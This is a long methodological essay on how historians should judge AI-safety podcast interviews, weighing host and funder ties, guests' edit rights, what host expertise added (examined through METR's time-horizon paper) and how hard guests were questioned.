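The Future of Life Institute puts its name in the title of its podcast, but listeners may know less about what it advocates. The Institute lobbies for regulation, and in March 2023 it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A guest who tells the host, Gus Docker, that the companies are moving too fast is agreeing with his employer, and a guest who opposes regulation might get a harder interview for disagreeing with it. To find out, a reader would have to compare the questions Docker asks guests on both sides.

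Two other ties are worth checking on this show. Some guests come from the Institute itself. Docker interviewed Meia Chita-Tegmark, for example, who co-founded the Institute that employed him. The Institute also makes grants, and a researcher who has received one, or plans to apply for one, has a reason to be polite about its campaigns, whatever Docker asks.

The Institute's spending on the podcast is uncertain. An analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety videos estimated it at $500,000 for 17 million views. In comments on the EA Forum, Trazzi objected that those views were for the Institute's entire channel. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the two people who did the analysis, conceded that he had perhaps guessed more on this entry than on any other. The $500,000 is therefore too unreliable to quote as the show's budget.

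Trazzi's own finances came up in the same exchange. He had a grant of $2,000 a week for short videos through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. He had completed four weeks, so he put the cost at $8,000, against the $24,000 in the analysis. Abramovitch stood by a higher figure because he was counting the value of every creator's time, paid or unpaid, and Trazzi eventually told him to feel free to use $26,000. The argument took place in about September 2025, more than a year after the last episode of The Inside View, so the grant is no reason to suspect the interviews with Holly Elmore in January 2024 or Owain Evans that August. To judge those, a reader would need to know who was paying Trazzi at the time.

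His sympathies are easier to document. Between June 2022 and July 2025, a period that includes the Elmore interview, he filmed and edited about 20 short clips on subjects such as AI policy and protests. He worked on a documentary about SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI, and shared news of campaigns by ControlAI and PauseAI, two groups that want governments to restrain AI development. He also asked whether anyone had tried paying Lex Fridman, who hosts a popular interview show, to invite more speakers aligned with effective altruism, and guessed that $20,000 to $100,000 an episode would be enough. The question shows that he sees podcasts at least partly as a way to spread a message. Anyone quoting him on protest should also check press reports for demonstrations he joined, and compare their dates with those of the recordings.

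But having a cause evidently did not stop Trazzi from inviting people who rejected it. In his comments, he also wrote that talking to several sceptics had shown him where arguments about AI alignment "might be wrong or simply overconfident", and that he wanted to help alignment researchers and the wider machine learning community talk to each other.

### Does everyone have ties?

Insiders can fairly reply that the field is small, and that almost anyone who understands the work well enough to ask about it has studied with, worked with or taken money from somebody in it. Refusing to trust any host with such ties would leave hardly any hosts, and none who could conduct a two-hour episode of AXRP. Some guests would not talk at that length to an outsider.

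I think this is a good argument against dismissing the interviews, but a bad excuse for leaving ties out. Having once shared a research group with a guest matters less than sharing an employer now, and a current employer matters most when the questions are about that employer. Listeners can't make these distinctions without the facts. If everyone in the field has ties, nobody need be embarrassed to state them, and Filan could have named his own employer when he named Rein's.

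The other defence is that philanthropic money frees a show from advertisers. Commercial podcasts need large audiences, and an advertiser would be unlikely to sponsor Filan's episode on program equilibrium. Grants and patrons make such an episode possible and spare the host from chasing outrage or famous guests. This is a real advantage, and it may be the main reason historians have these detailed interviews at all.

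A mattress company doesn't care what anyone says about METR or Open Philanthropy, but funders of AI safety have views about the field, and they often support the guests' organisations as well as the show. Coefficient Giving now pays for both AXRP and 80,000 Hours, so an interviewer who annoyed it could not turn to the other show's funder instead. I know of no case in which Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund tried to influence a question, and small donations from patrons give Filan some independence. But a host who wants next year's grant may avoid awkward questions without being told to, and episodes about the funders' own decisions are the place to look for this.

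## Establishing what the guest could preview, cut and re-record

Editing can also remove an awkward question after the host has asked it. Producers cut stumbles and dull stretches before they release an episode, and on some shows the guest helps decide what else to cut. The published transcript normally matches the released audio, so someone reading an orderly two-hour conversation can't tell whether the original lasted five hours.

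*Edit rights* are the guest's agreed power to see questions in advance, or to cut or re-record answers before publication. They are separate from the tidying that producers choose to do themselves, though outsiders usually cannot tell who removed a passage.

### How 80,000 Hours made an episode

Kearney Capuano and Aaron Bergman, of the effective altruism group at Georgetown University, interviewed Wiblin and his producer, Keiran Harris, about how they worked. 80,000 Hours released the conversation on a second podcast feed and listed it among the first three episodes there in *Introducing 80k After Hours* (2022). They probably recorded it in 2021, since the main show's first episode came out in June 2017 and Wiblin says the show had begun four years earlier.

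Wiblin said guests could look at all the questions before recording and drop any they didn't like. Harris told guests to relax, because they could cut whatever they wanted afterwards. If a brilliant but inexperienced guest struggled, the team was happy to record several sessions.

An audio engineer then took out filler words and false starts, and Harris cut unproductive questions, including those the guest had no good answer to or effectively didn't answer. He moved the most engaging section to the start, so an episode might open with something the guest had said three hours in. Guests received a transcript and could cut passages or record them again. "We never, ever use anything that the guests wouldn't want us to use," Harris said. He didn't specify whether they saw the whole conversation or a version he had already trimmed.

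The amount Harris cut varied widely between guests. The author Cal Newport spoke so fluently that Harris used almost all of his two hours. Other guests recorded for 10, 12 or 14 hours, which Harris cut to a two-hour episode, so listeners heard between a fifth and a seventh of what the guest had said. Harris was pleased that nobody had ever complained about the joins, which suggests they are hard to hear.

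The Georgetown interview went through the same process. Harris explains in his introduction that Capuano left after about an hour and that the team then rearranged the sections, so she appears to drop out of the conversation, come back and drop out again. Near the end, Bergman says he thinks his guests cut a question about the nature of consciousness from his list, which readers would not otherwise have known he planned to ask. He asks it anyway, and they answer.

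### Do guests say more if they can take it back?

Wiblin accepted that these terms made for "a very softball interview" but didn't see that as a problem. He wanted to understand how guests saw the world, and he thought people explained themselves better when they didn't feel threatened. A guest who can't cut anything has to say what they think while imagining how someone might use each phrase against them. Wiblin had felt this strain himself as a guest on other shows. Harris added that such guests will always be too careful, because a slip could be a disaster, while a frank answer makes the interview only slightly better. A guest with edit rights can speak first and decide afterwards what to cut.

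This is convincing about what happens in the studio, but the listener hears only the edited episode. Guests with edit rights may make remarks that feel risky at the time, then keep them because they look harmless in the transcript. They may also cut remarks that they made easily but that looked risky afterwards. Nobody outside the show can count either kind. The gain is probably larger on technical matters, and the loss is probably larger when the guest is talking about an employer, a funder or a colleague.

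A guest who changes jobs before the release, as Richard Moulange did, may read the transcript with a new employer in mind, though there is no evidence that Moulange removed anything.

Wiblin doubted that edit rights would make powerful people candid. He thought leaders with many stakeholders to please would have to cut "anything interesting" for fear of losing their jobs, so he preferred to interview them after they had resigned or retired. A relaxed tone in the episodes that Holden Karnofsky recorded while running Open Philanthropy is therefore not evidence that he was fully candid.

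Wiblin found politicians a harder case. He conceded that letting one preview the questions and cut the answers would sound ridiculous, and that powerful people should sometimes face hard questions. But he suggested that even Joe Biden might give a better account of his priorities if his staff could remove the gaffes, since a trained politician will evade a hostile question anyway. Yet elsewhere in the conversation he said that politicians made unpromising guests because almost none of them would be candid on his show. If the right to cut answers really made guarded people more candid, one would expect it to help politicians most.

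Some of the candour credited to edit rights may also have other causes. In *hugob's quick takes*, a forum user quotes an essay in which Wiblin wrote that the best moments often come after two and a half hours, once he and the guest have let their guard down. Wiblin also jokes and swears to get people off their script, and he suspects that friends are more relaxed with him because they trust him. A long, informal interview with a friend might be just as frank if the guest couldn't cut anything. Testing this would mean comparing similar interviews with and without edit rights, or comparing the released episodes with the raw recordings, which the show would have to provide.

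### A newspaper's rule

Newspapers have argued over a similar arrangement. During the 2012 presidential campaign, American reporters who interviewed Barack Obama's strategists would send the best quotations to the campaign for approval, and the campaign often rejected them. That September, *The New York Times* instructed its reporters to refuse if a source demanded, "as a condition of an interview", that the source or a press aide be allowed to review, approve or edit quotes afterwards, according to the memo printed in HuffPost's *New York Times Announces Policy Ending Quote Approval*. The paper's executive editor, Jill Abramson, thought the practice put too much control over journalism "in the wrong place", according to KUNC's *New York Times bans practice of allowing sources to approve quotes* (2012).

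The memo covered sources who demanded approval, whereas 80,000 Hours offered it without being asked. But a reporter who must refuse a source's request for a veto could hardly volunteer one, so a *Times* reporter working under the 2012 rule could not have promised a guest what Harris promised.

iMediaEthics' *Will NYT use more blind quotes and anonymous sources* reports a case for quote approval from Peter Baker, one of the paper's White House correspondents. He recalls that the practice grew out of a wish to print fewer anonymous quotations. In the late Clinton years, editors sent reporters back to unnamed sources to ask whether they would put their names to particular lines. This resembles Wiblin's argument, since people who can check their words may put more on the record. But Baker's colleagues were planning to print those lines anyway, without a name, whereas a podcast guest who refuses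 permission keeps the words from being published at all.

Journalists disagreed about how much control to give sources. In a poll by Poynter, a journalism institute, 202 readers (63%) said they never even let sources review quotes. Ben Smith, then editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, told his staff to avoid quote approval if possible and otherwise to be open with readers about it, according to Poynter's *Dan Rather*. 80,000 Hours was open about its terms in a general way when it released the Georgetown interview, but few readers of a single transcript will look for a behind-the-scenes episode on a different feed.

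### Which terms apply to which episode

Harris was describing the practice of about 2021, and the show changed a good deal both before and after that. The first episodes probably had lighter editing. Wiblin made them by himself until Harris joined about 14 episodes in, and Harris remembers him just turning on a digital recorder and getting as much information as he could.

The public evidence for 2025 and 2026 concerns only the team's own editing. 80,000 Hours' *Open positions to grow our podcast team* (2025) describes a producer who would suggest cuts, reorder segments and pick out passages that needed clarifying. *Changes to the 80k podcast* mentions editing the questions before an interview and streamlining the recording afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Expression of interest* (2026) describes video editors "making a lot of cuts" suggested by producers and content editors. 80,000 Hours' *Producer*,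 an advertisement that closed in late August 2026, still includes cuts and reordering in the job, and says the new producer might also sit in on recordings to guide the host. The work has grown since 2021, when the entire podcast team was four people; in May 2026 80,000 Hours credited four video and audio editors on a short solo video by Wiblin.

The team does not say in any of these whether guests may still preview questions, cut answers or re-record them, and no public statement found from 2025 or 2026 settles it. A team would be unlikely to announce such a policy in a job advertisement, so its absence there is weak evidence that the team has dropped it. It is reasonable to assume that a recent guest could still cut answers, because the team once offered this so freely. Anyone who relies on this should call it an assumption or ask the team.

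On AXRP's website, Filan names everyone who has edited the show: Finan Adamson from February 2021, Jack Garrett from March 2022 and Kate Brunotts since October 2024. Amber Dawn Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022. Neither the home page nor the About page has a policy on what the editors remove or whether guests may review an episode. The correction to Caspar Oesterheld's episode is a hint, because Filan left the mistaken answer in. Under the terms Harris described, Oesterheld could have re-recorded the passage, leaving no trace of the mistake. But he may have noticed it only after the release, and one correction doesn't establish a rule.

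It is unclear what guests of the Future of Life Institute Podcast and The Inside View may cut, and the terms at 80,000 Hours don't tell us. For example, readers should treat the gaps in Michaël Trazzi's conversation with Jeffrey Ladish differently depending on whether Trazzi found the missing parts dull or Ladish wanted them removed.

The quickest way to find out about a particular episode is to write to the guest and ask whether they saw the questions beforehand, requested cuts or re-recorded anything. Guests have less reason than hosts to defend a show's methods, although they may be reluctant to say what they removed.

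### Citing an edited conversation

Suppose a 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast includes no question to a funder about a grant that failed. Wiblin may not have thought of the question. The funder may have struck it from the list, answered it so weakly that Harris cut the exchange, or removed it after reading the transcript. A report can therefore say that the published interview does not discuss the grant, but not that Wiblin didn't ask about it. If the same subject is missing from twenty episodes with unconnected guests, the show's choices are a more likely explanation, since every guest is unlikely to have asked for the same cut.

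A fluent answer is weak evidence that the guest was confident. Wiblin pointed out that guests sound better on his show than they would in real life, because the team removes their hesitations and "anything stupid that they say". The hesitations are cut from the audio as well as the text. Harris also cut Wiblin's lame jokes and sillier remarks, so a transcript can make the host seem sharper than he was during the recording.

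Edit rights make the surviving statements more useful in one respect. A guest who could have withdrawn a claim but let it stand has come close to endorsing it, and can't easily call it a slip of the tongue later. This holds only if the guest read the transcript. 80,000 Hours sent it to guests who wanted to see it, and some busy guests presumably didn't read it. Even a carefully checked interview is better evidence of what someone was willing to defend in public than of what they told colleagues.

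The order of topics in an episode proves very little, because sections may have been moved in editing. The opening subject may come first because Harris found it lively, regardless of how important the guest thought it was. A guest who seems to soften after an hour of questioning may have recorded the softer passage first. Harris discouraged speakers from referring back to earlier parts of the conversation, because such references make sections hard to move. Those references would also have been a reader's best clue to the original order. Some recent episodes start with a "cold open", typically a short extract from later in the conversation. 80,000 Hours labels the cold open in the chapter list of an episode recorded in November 2025, which makes that rearrangement easy to spot.

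The order of remarks is more reliable within one continuous exchange, where a reader can still check whether the host used a loaded word before the guest did. But re-recording can change the order even there. It can also make a passage newer than the recording date in the show notes, which matters if an argument depends on what the guest knew in a particular week.

Comparing the audio with the transcript will catch transcription errors, but it won't recover anything the editors removed from both. It is worth doing whenever a quotation depends on a number, a name or a "not", and for every quotation if software made the transcript. Listening also helps in judging tone. In the Georgetown episode, Harris introduces himself as a "former White House chef in the Nixon administration", and readers of the transcript have only common sense to tell them he is joking. In video, a jump in the picture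 can reveal a cut, though an editor can hide it by switching to a second camera with a different angle.

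## Judging what the host's expertise added

A knowledgeable host can easily get credit for things the guest would have told anyone. To find out what the host contributed, a reader can list what the guest says that isn't in the guest's own papers and talks, then find the question that led to each item. The host's expertise deserves credit for an item only if an interviewer without that expertise would probably not have asked the question.

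The test is easiest to apply to AXRP, because its transcripts timestamp each change of speaker. Filan's episode with David Rein also suits it well, since Rein mainly discussed a long paper that anyone can compare with his answers.

### What Rein added to his paper

METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long the successful attempts took. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

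*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon measure. Using 170 tasks and models released since 2019, the paper found that the time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. Rein is one of its 26 authors.

About 15 minutes into the AXRP episode, Filan raised a problem with timing only the people who succeed at a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, he said, and so does solving a simple kind of differential equation if you know how. Far fewer people know how to solve the equation, but the two tasks look equally hard when measured by human time, so the measure might group together tasks of very different difficulty. To ask this, Filan needed to know some mathematics and understand how METR rates its tasks, which Rein had explained moments earlier.

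Rein answered that METR wanted to leave expertise out. Other tests already ranked questions by how few people could answer them, and models did very well on those, even on Mathematical Olympiad problems, while still failing at fairly ordinary tasks. He hoped task length alone would come closer to measuring agency, roughly the number of actions a task requires, though he called this speculative.

Kwa and colleagues give other reasons for ignoring failed attempts. Collecting enough of them would have been impractical, and people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early. Rein repeated some of this later in the episode. His remarks on expertise and agency, which Filan's example prompted, are a separate argument about what the measure is for.

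Later work suggests that Filan was right to ask whether human time tracks difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This differs from the problem Filan had raised, which was that tasks of the same length might vary in difficulty.

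An appendix to the original paper contains a possible reason. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Neither Filan nor Rein mentioned this.

Filan's next good question was about messiness, and a host would have to read well past the paper's headline finding to think of it. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks on 16 features of difficult real-world work, such as scarce resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Filan had noticed that people seldom discussed this result. He asked whether the time a task takes humans or its messiness would better predict success if METR could use only one, and what METR should measure if both mattered.

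Rein didn't choose between them, saying that people disagree about what counts as messy. He said one of his colleagues would call practically none of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them and the instructions specify what to do. The paper already lists automatic scoring among the ways its tasks differ from real ones. The interview adds that someone at METR thought the objection applied to nearly all of METR's tasks.

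Filan's question about a diagram in an appendix was the one that most clearly required close reading. The diagram shows that GPT-4 and later models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, much more than older models do. Filan wondered whether companies had begun to train on similar data, or had all started training their models for software engineering. Rein said he didn't know, but guessed that the pattern might come from the scaffold, the program that lets a model take actions and see their results, because GPT-2 fails completely inside it.

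The paper gives this guess little support. Kwa and colleagues ran their versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the same scaffold as GPT-4, and only GPT-2 got an automatic zero on the longer tasks. The scaffold might therefore explain GPT-2's position in the diagram, but it hardly explains the positions of the other older models. Filan's expertise drew a useful admission of ignorance from a co-author, but also an explanation that readers should probably discard.

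Both men also knew the arguments that had followed the paper. Rein brought up Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which models an agent as running a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute that a task would take a person. The agent's chance of success is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the length of the task in human time and *h* is the 50% time horizon, so the chance halves each time the task grows by *h*. Filan recalled a reply by Lawrence Chan, who had found that METR's own S-shaped logistic curve fitted better, though Filan thought it used more parameters. Rein agreed about the fit, but said he didn't know how much weight to give it against the simplicity of Ord's model.

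A reader can take this one step further than they did. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues put the 80% horizon between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon. This favours the logistic curve, but not decisively, because Kwa and colleagues used that curve to estimate both horizons.

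### The best find came from a simple question

Filan asked whether AI progress was now faster than exponential. Anyone who had seen the newest models above the line on METR's graph could have asked the same thing. In his reply, Rein said that, as he remembered it, his colleague Ben West made the first version of the graph in December 2024 using only that year's models, which showed the time horizon doubling every four months. The team then added older models to see whether the trend went further back, and got the seven-month figure as well.

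The paper puts the seven-month trend first and treats the faster growth since 2024 as a possible acceleration. According to Rein, the authors saw the fast trend first, but someone who had read only the paper would probably assume they found the long trend and then noticed a recent departure from it.

His best guess, with very low confidence, was that the four-month trend now applied. The guess held up well over the following months. One of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since publication, which works out to a doubling about every three and a half months.

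Filan also asked how much the paper had cost, a question that required no technical expertise. Kwa and colleagues report 2,529 hours of human attempts. Rein guessed that the attempts at the main set of tasks had cost somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The answer matters because Rein expected the cost of timing people on ever longer tasks to limit how long METR could keep using the measure.

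Comparing the episode with the paper also shows what the interview left out. Early on, Filan pointed out that people work at different speeds and asked whose time counted. Rein explained that METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of relevant expertise. He didn't mention that when METR gave contractors a few programming jobs from its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. What "a two-hour task" means therefore depends heavily on who is timed, and Kwa and colleagues report this result in the paper's main text.

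### The same measure on other shows

The hours in a model's "two-hour horizon" describe human labour, not how long the model can work alone. METR puts this confusion first in its list of common misreadings, and a reader who knows the measure only from a short news item might share it. Rein explained the difference in his first few minutes on AXRP. The explanation is one of the most useful things in the episode, but Filan's expertise had little to do with it, since he had only asked Rein to describe the paper.

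Specialist shows with audiences beyond AI safety have covered many of the same topics. Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed Rein and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, in May 2026. The episode guide in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* lists almost ten minutes on faults in benchmarks and on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) before the conversation turns to time horizons. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, interviewed another of the paper's authors, Joel Becker, in February 2026. That episode has chapters on where the measure came from, how METR picked its tasks and what people get wrong about the results.

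The chapter titles show that hosts outside the AI safety community thought of several of the subjects that make Filan's episode valuable, though they can't show whether the questions were any good. The Latent Space interview also helps check Rein's story about December 2024, which he qualified with "if my memory is right". Becker worked on the same paper, so a reader can compare his account of its origin with Rein's.

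### Evans talks to Trazzi, then to Filan

Trazzi's August 2024 interview on The Inside View, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, is available in full. It lasts about two and a quarter hours and covers two of Evans's papers. One tests language models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and the other shows that a model can infer a fact from hints scattered through its training data.

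Evans had also spoken publicly about some of this, so the comparison can't rely on his papers alone. In his talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) had already explained how a model can reach a conclusion without writing out the steps, why that matters for safety, and what happens as models get larger. When he repeated these points to Trazzi eight months later, he may have explained them more clearly, but Trazzi can't take credit for uncovering them.

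The last half hour is a better place to look for new material. According to the chapter list for The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast, *Leading Indicators of AI Danger*, Trazzi moves on from the papers to Evans's research style, the possible harm from his work and how other people had received it. A host doesn't need technical training to ask where someone's ideas come from, though training helps them notice when the answer is too neat. Trazzi also asked Evans questions from Twitter users, and if one of those drew out something new, the credit belongs to the person who sent it.

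Evans went on AXRP in 2025, in an episode Filan lists as "Owain Evans on LLM Psychology". The title suggests a different subject, but it doesn't show whether Filan built on Trazzi's interview. He may have chosen the subject because Evans had newer work. Better evidence would be a question that starts from something Evans told Trazzi, or a long stretch of new material where Filan could have asked for the basics again. Repeated questions can also help a reader see whether Evans changed his mind in the months between. If the second transcript shows no sign of the first, the two interviews are best treated as separate sources.

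### What an outsider could do too

The hosts at 80,000 Hours used to build deliberately on other people's interviews. In the Georgetown conversation that 80,000 Hours released, Wiblin said he liked to wait until an author with a new book had finished a round of other shows, listen to those interviews, and then invite the author on. Sometimes the team opened an episode with one of the guest's existing talks so that the interview could begin where the talk ended. Harris said they sometimes prepared five to ten pages of questions that they never used.

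This preparation matters more because Wiblin said he was an expert on almost none of the subjects he covered. He knew the AI safety community well, but he had to read up on a guest's field like a good newspaper reporter. When one of his episodes goes deep into virology or institutional economics, that depth probably comes more from his reading than from his membership of the community.

Filan's preparation shows in small ways. Rein described a very easy task in which a model has to guess which file contains a password, and said one of the files was called "password". Filan corrected him that the file is called "credentials" in the paper, which makes the task slightly less easy. Filan was less precise when relying on what he had picked up from colleagues. He had forgotten the title of the paper by his former CHAI colleague and admitted that he remembered very little of it.

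Wiblin also thought that longer interviews went deeper. By the third or fourth hour, he said, guests have used up what they tell every other show and have to respond to what the host has just said. He argued that it was also more efficient to interview fewer people for longer, because reading the guest's book and finding a time to record take the same effort whether the conversation lasts twenty minutes or four hours. But he was judging his own show, and he had chosen guests who could keep going for that long.

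The Rein episode only partly supports this. The exchange about expertise came within twenty minutes and the history of the graph within fifty, but one valuable admission came after almost an hour and a half. Rein said METR had tried to analyse tasks by the number of actions they required and had struggled to learn much from it. When Filan asked whether METR might develop a model based on that number, Rein said he had grown more pessimistic about the idea, though he thought he might try again.

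Rein had first raised the analysis without being asked. Filan had just spent about six minutes retelling part of *Inventing Temperature*, a book about how scientists learned to make reliable thermometers, and had wondered whether orderly trends in AI might arise from messy details, as they do in thermodynamics. Rein liked the comparison and began discussing other ways of modelling success and failure. A reporter with a twenty-minute slot wouldn't have had time for the detour, and an editor might well have cut it.

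Any outsider could publish a full transcript with timestamps, which lets readers see which question prompted an answer and check the answer against the paper. Interviewers also don't need friends in the field to prepare or to run long episodes, though they do need money. Wiblin said openly that philanthropic funding let his show spend half an hour on practical advice that might interest six people. Shows that carry advertising can still cover technical detail. Machine Learning Street Talk stopped for a sponsor two minutes into its METR episode but still spent ten minutes on the faults of benchmarks.

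Membership in the community makes guests easier to book and may help a host hear about arguments that never reached a journal, such as Chan's reply to Ord, which Filan recalled. But Ord and METR published their work openly, so a diligent outsider could have found the debate in a day or two of reading.

### Terms that nobody explains

Harris disliked jargon and thought it especially risky when a host interviews friends, who slip into the terms they use in private without noticing that nobody else knows them. Wiblin found that a conversation with a friend could become "in-group-y" and aimless if he hadn't prepared enough. His most successful interviews with friends covered a specific topic the friend was an expert on.

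Preparation has a similar drawback. Harris said that he and Wiblin sometimes read so much about a subject that they could follow a conversation easily, but when they played it to people new to the topic, those listeners couldn't follow it at all. Audio makes this worse because listeners can't see a chart. The correlation diagram that Filan and Rein discuss, for example, is hard to picture without the appendix.

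When Rein mentioned "Jensen", Filan explained that he meant the head of Nvidia. He also told listeners that the 8 million tokens of text METR allowed a model on each task came to about six Bibles. But he didn't explain Elo, a rating system from chess, and neither man defined "Pareto frontier", Rein's term for the best available trade-offs between cost and success, though a reader can quickly look up both.

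Failing to explain who someone is can do more harm, because listeners may not realise that anything is missing. When Filan cited Lawrence Chan's defence of the logistic curve, neither he nor Rein told listeners that Chan had co-written the METR paper. Someone new to the field could easily have taken Chan for an independent referee between METR and Ord.

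## Judging how hard the guest was pressed

An expert host who notices a weak answer still has to decide whether to object, and tone is a poor guide to whether the host did. Rob Wiblin laughs at the grimmest subjects, a habit his producer, Keiran Harris, teased him about in the Georgetown conversation that 80,000 Hours released. A cheerful exchange about human extinction is therefore weak evidence of whether he accepted the guest's argument. Daniel Filan tends to introduce his most awkward objections with "I guess".

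The wording of the questions is better evidence than the interviewer's tone, and sociologists have studied it closely in news interviews. Clayman and Fox (2017) note that journalists in both the United States and Britain reliably maintain a neutral manner, but their questions vary much more in how strongly they challenge the guest. Someone who listens only for a hostile tone could miss most of that variation.

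### Five measures from presidential news conferences

The sociologists Steven Clayman and John Heritage developed a way to score reporters' questions to US presidents. Clayman, Elliott and colleagues (2006) used four measures to trace a long decline in deference to the president. In *When Does the Watchdog Bark*, Clayman, Heritage and colleagues (2007) applied five measures to 4,608 questions from 164 news conferences between 1953 and 2000.

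*Initiative* is how enterprising the interviewer is in asking a question. Coders look for an opening statement that sets up the question, several questions in one turn, and a follow-up. A question needs at least two of these to count as showing initiative.

*Directness* is the absence of cautious phrases such as "I'd like to ask" or "could you tell us". The first draws attention to the reporter's wish to ask, and the second implies that the president may be unable or unwilling to answer.

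*Assertiveness* is how strongly the wording favors a particular answer. Coders score it only for yes/no questions. "Aren't we in an economic downturn?" favors a yes, and so does a plain question that follows a gloomy statement about unemployment.

*Adversarialness* is how strongly a question opposes the president or the administration. A critical opening statement scores higher if the reporter treats it as true than if the reporter asks the president to respond to it.

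*Accountability* is whether the question asks the president to justify a policy. "Why did you" leaves open whether he has a good reason, while "How could you" implies he probably doesn't.

The invented questions below apply the measures to OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

| Measure | Softball version | Hard version |
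|---|---|---|
| Initiative | How is the 20% coming along? | OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power. How much have you received, and who keeps count? |
| Directness | Could I ask whether you'd be able to say who can cancel the pledge? | Who can cancel the pledge? |
| Assertiveness | Is the pledge binding? | Isn't the pledge just a statement of intent? |
| Adversarialness | Some people think commercial pressure will break the pledge. What would you tell them? | Commercial pressure will break the pledge. What will you do then? |
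| Accountability | Why did OpenAI promise a share of what it had already secured? | How could OpenAI call this serious when it covers only what it had already secured? |

Some of these features are much easier to score consistently than others. Clayman and colleagues had 14 coders work in pairs, then rescored ten conferences. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which accounts for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.99 for whether a turn contained several questions, but only 0.66 for whether a question was adversarial as a whole. Someone scoring a podcast alone should therefore trust their count of plain features more than their overall sense of hostility.

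The subject of a question also made a large difference. After Clayman and colleagues allowed for the economy, the president's term and the long-term trend, the odds of a higher adversarialness score were 60% lower for questions about foreign or military affairs than for those about domestic affairs. A single toughness score for a podcast episode would hide such differences, so it is better to score only the questions about one subject, such as a company's promise.

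### Adapting the measures to a podcast

At a presidential news conference, most reporters ask one prepared question before the president calls on somebody else. Clayman and colleagues could therefore count any further question from the same reporter as a follow-up. On a podcast, that rule would count almost every question as a follow-up. For podcasts, a *follow-up question* is better defined as one that responds to the answer just given instead of moving to the next topic.

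Asking several things at once is also weaker evidence of pressure on a podcast. Harris named compound questions as one of Wiblin's bad habits, and gave the example of asking together what a study found and what the guest plans to do next. Nobody would find that threatening. Compound questions can even reduce the pressure, because guests can answer the part they like and talk for so long that everyone forgets the rest.

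Cautious phrasing is common among researchers who are about to disagree, so it may reflect manners more than deference. The scheme also scores only questions, because it was designed to study journalists. A reader judging how hard a guest was pressed should also note whether each answer addressed the question and, if it didn't, whether the host returned to it. Both are matters of judgement, so it helps to quote the exchange along with the score.

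### Wiblin's case for objecting once

Wiblin is open about how soft his format is. In the 80,000 Hours conversation, he said he would rather choose guests with an unusual and instructive view of the world and spend hours getting them to explain it. People assume, he said, that a serious interviewer should be slightly adversarial and expose a weak argument or an unsuspected fault in the guest. Guests may also cut their answers afterwards, as part of the same approach.

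He also doubts that hostile questions get guests with media training to reveal much. If they won't discuss one subject, he would rather ask about another, although he accepts that very powerful people should sometimes face harder questions.

His way of disagreeing follows from this. He had found that when he argued the opposite of what a guest had said, the guest very often just repeated the point. So he objects once, lets the guest reply, and leaves listeners to decide who was right.

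Wiblin admitted that some listeners then assume he agrees with the guest. He could say that he still disagrees, but he would think it rude not to let the guest answer, and they would repeat the argument. He prefers to save the time and leave his opinion unclear, trusting regular listeners to learn roughly what he thinks. Someone who finds a single transcript through a search engine doesn't have that background. When Wiblin moves on after a guest's reply, a historian can't treat his silence as agreement, let alone as evidence that the AI safety community agreed.

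Pressing hard also has drawbacks. When the CBS anchor Dan Rather aggressively questioned Vice President George Bush about the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales, critics accused him of acting like a prosecutor. Clayman (2002) uses the case to show how a journalist's duty to challenge self-serving answers can conflict with the duty to appear impartial. An argument about the interviewer's conduct does little for people who wanted to know what the politician did.

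Wiblin's argument about evasion is less convincing from a historian's point of view. When a guest evades a clear question, the transcript at least shows that they had a chance to answer it. If the host never asks, a reader can't tell whether the guest had a good answer, a bad one or none. Repetition can also be informative, because a guest who gives the same reply to three different objections may have nothing better to offer.

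His distinction between interesting thinkers and powerful people also leaves out many guests on these shows. A senior researcher at an AI company may have ideas that deserve a patient hearing and may also be asking the public to trust their employer's promise.

### One promise, two interviewers

Jan Leike was in that position in the summer of 2023. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the company's new Superalignment team, which aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Leike discussed the plan with Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* and with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours.

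These counts were made for this reference and cover all of Filan's interview and the first two hours of Wiblin's. Filan asked two questions about the 20% and Wiblin asked four. One of Filan's and two of Wiblin's were about whether the team would get a similar or larger share as OpenAI acquired more computing power. The only follow-ups were two of Wiblin's. Neither host asked what would hold OpenAI to its promise.

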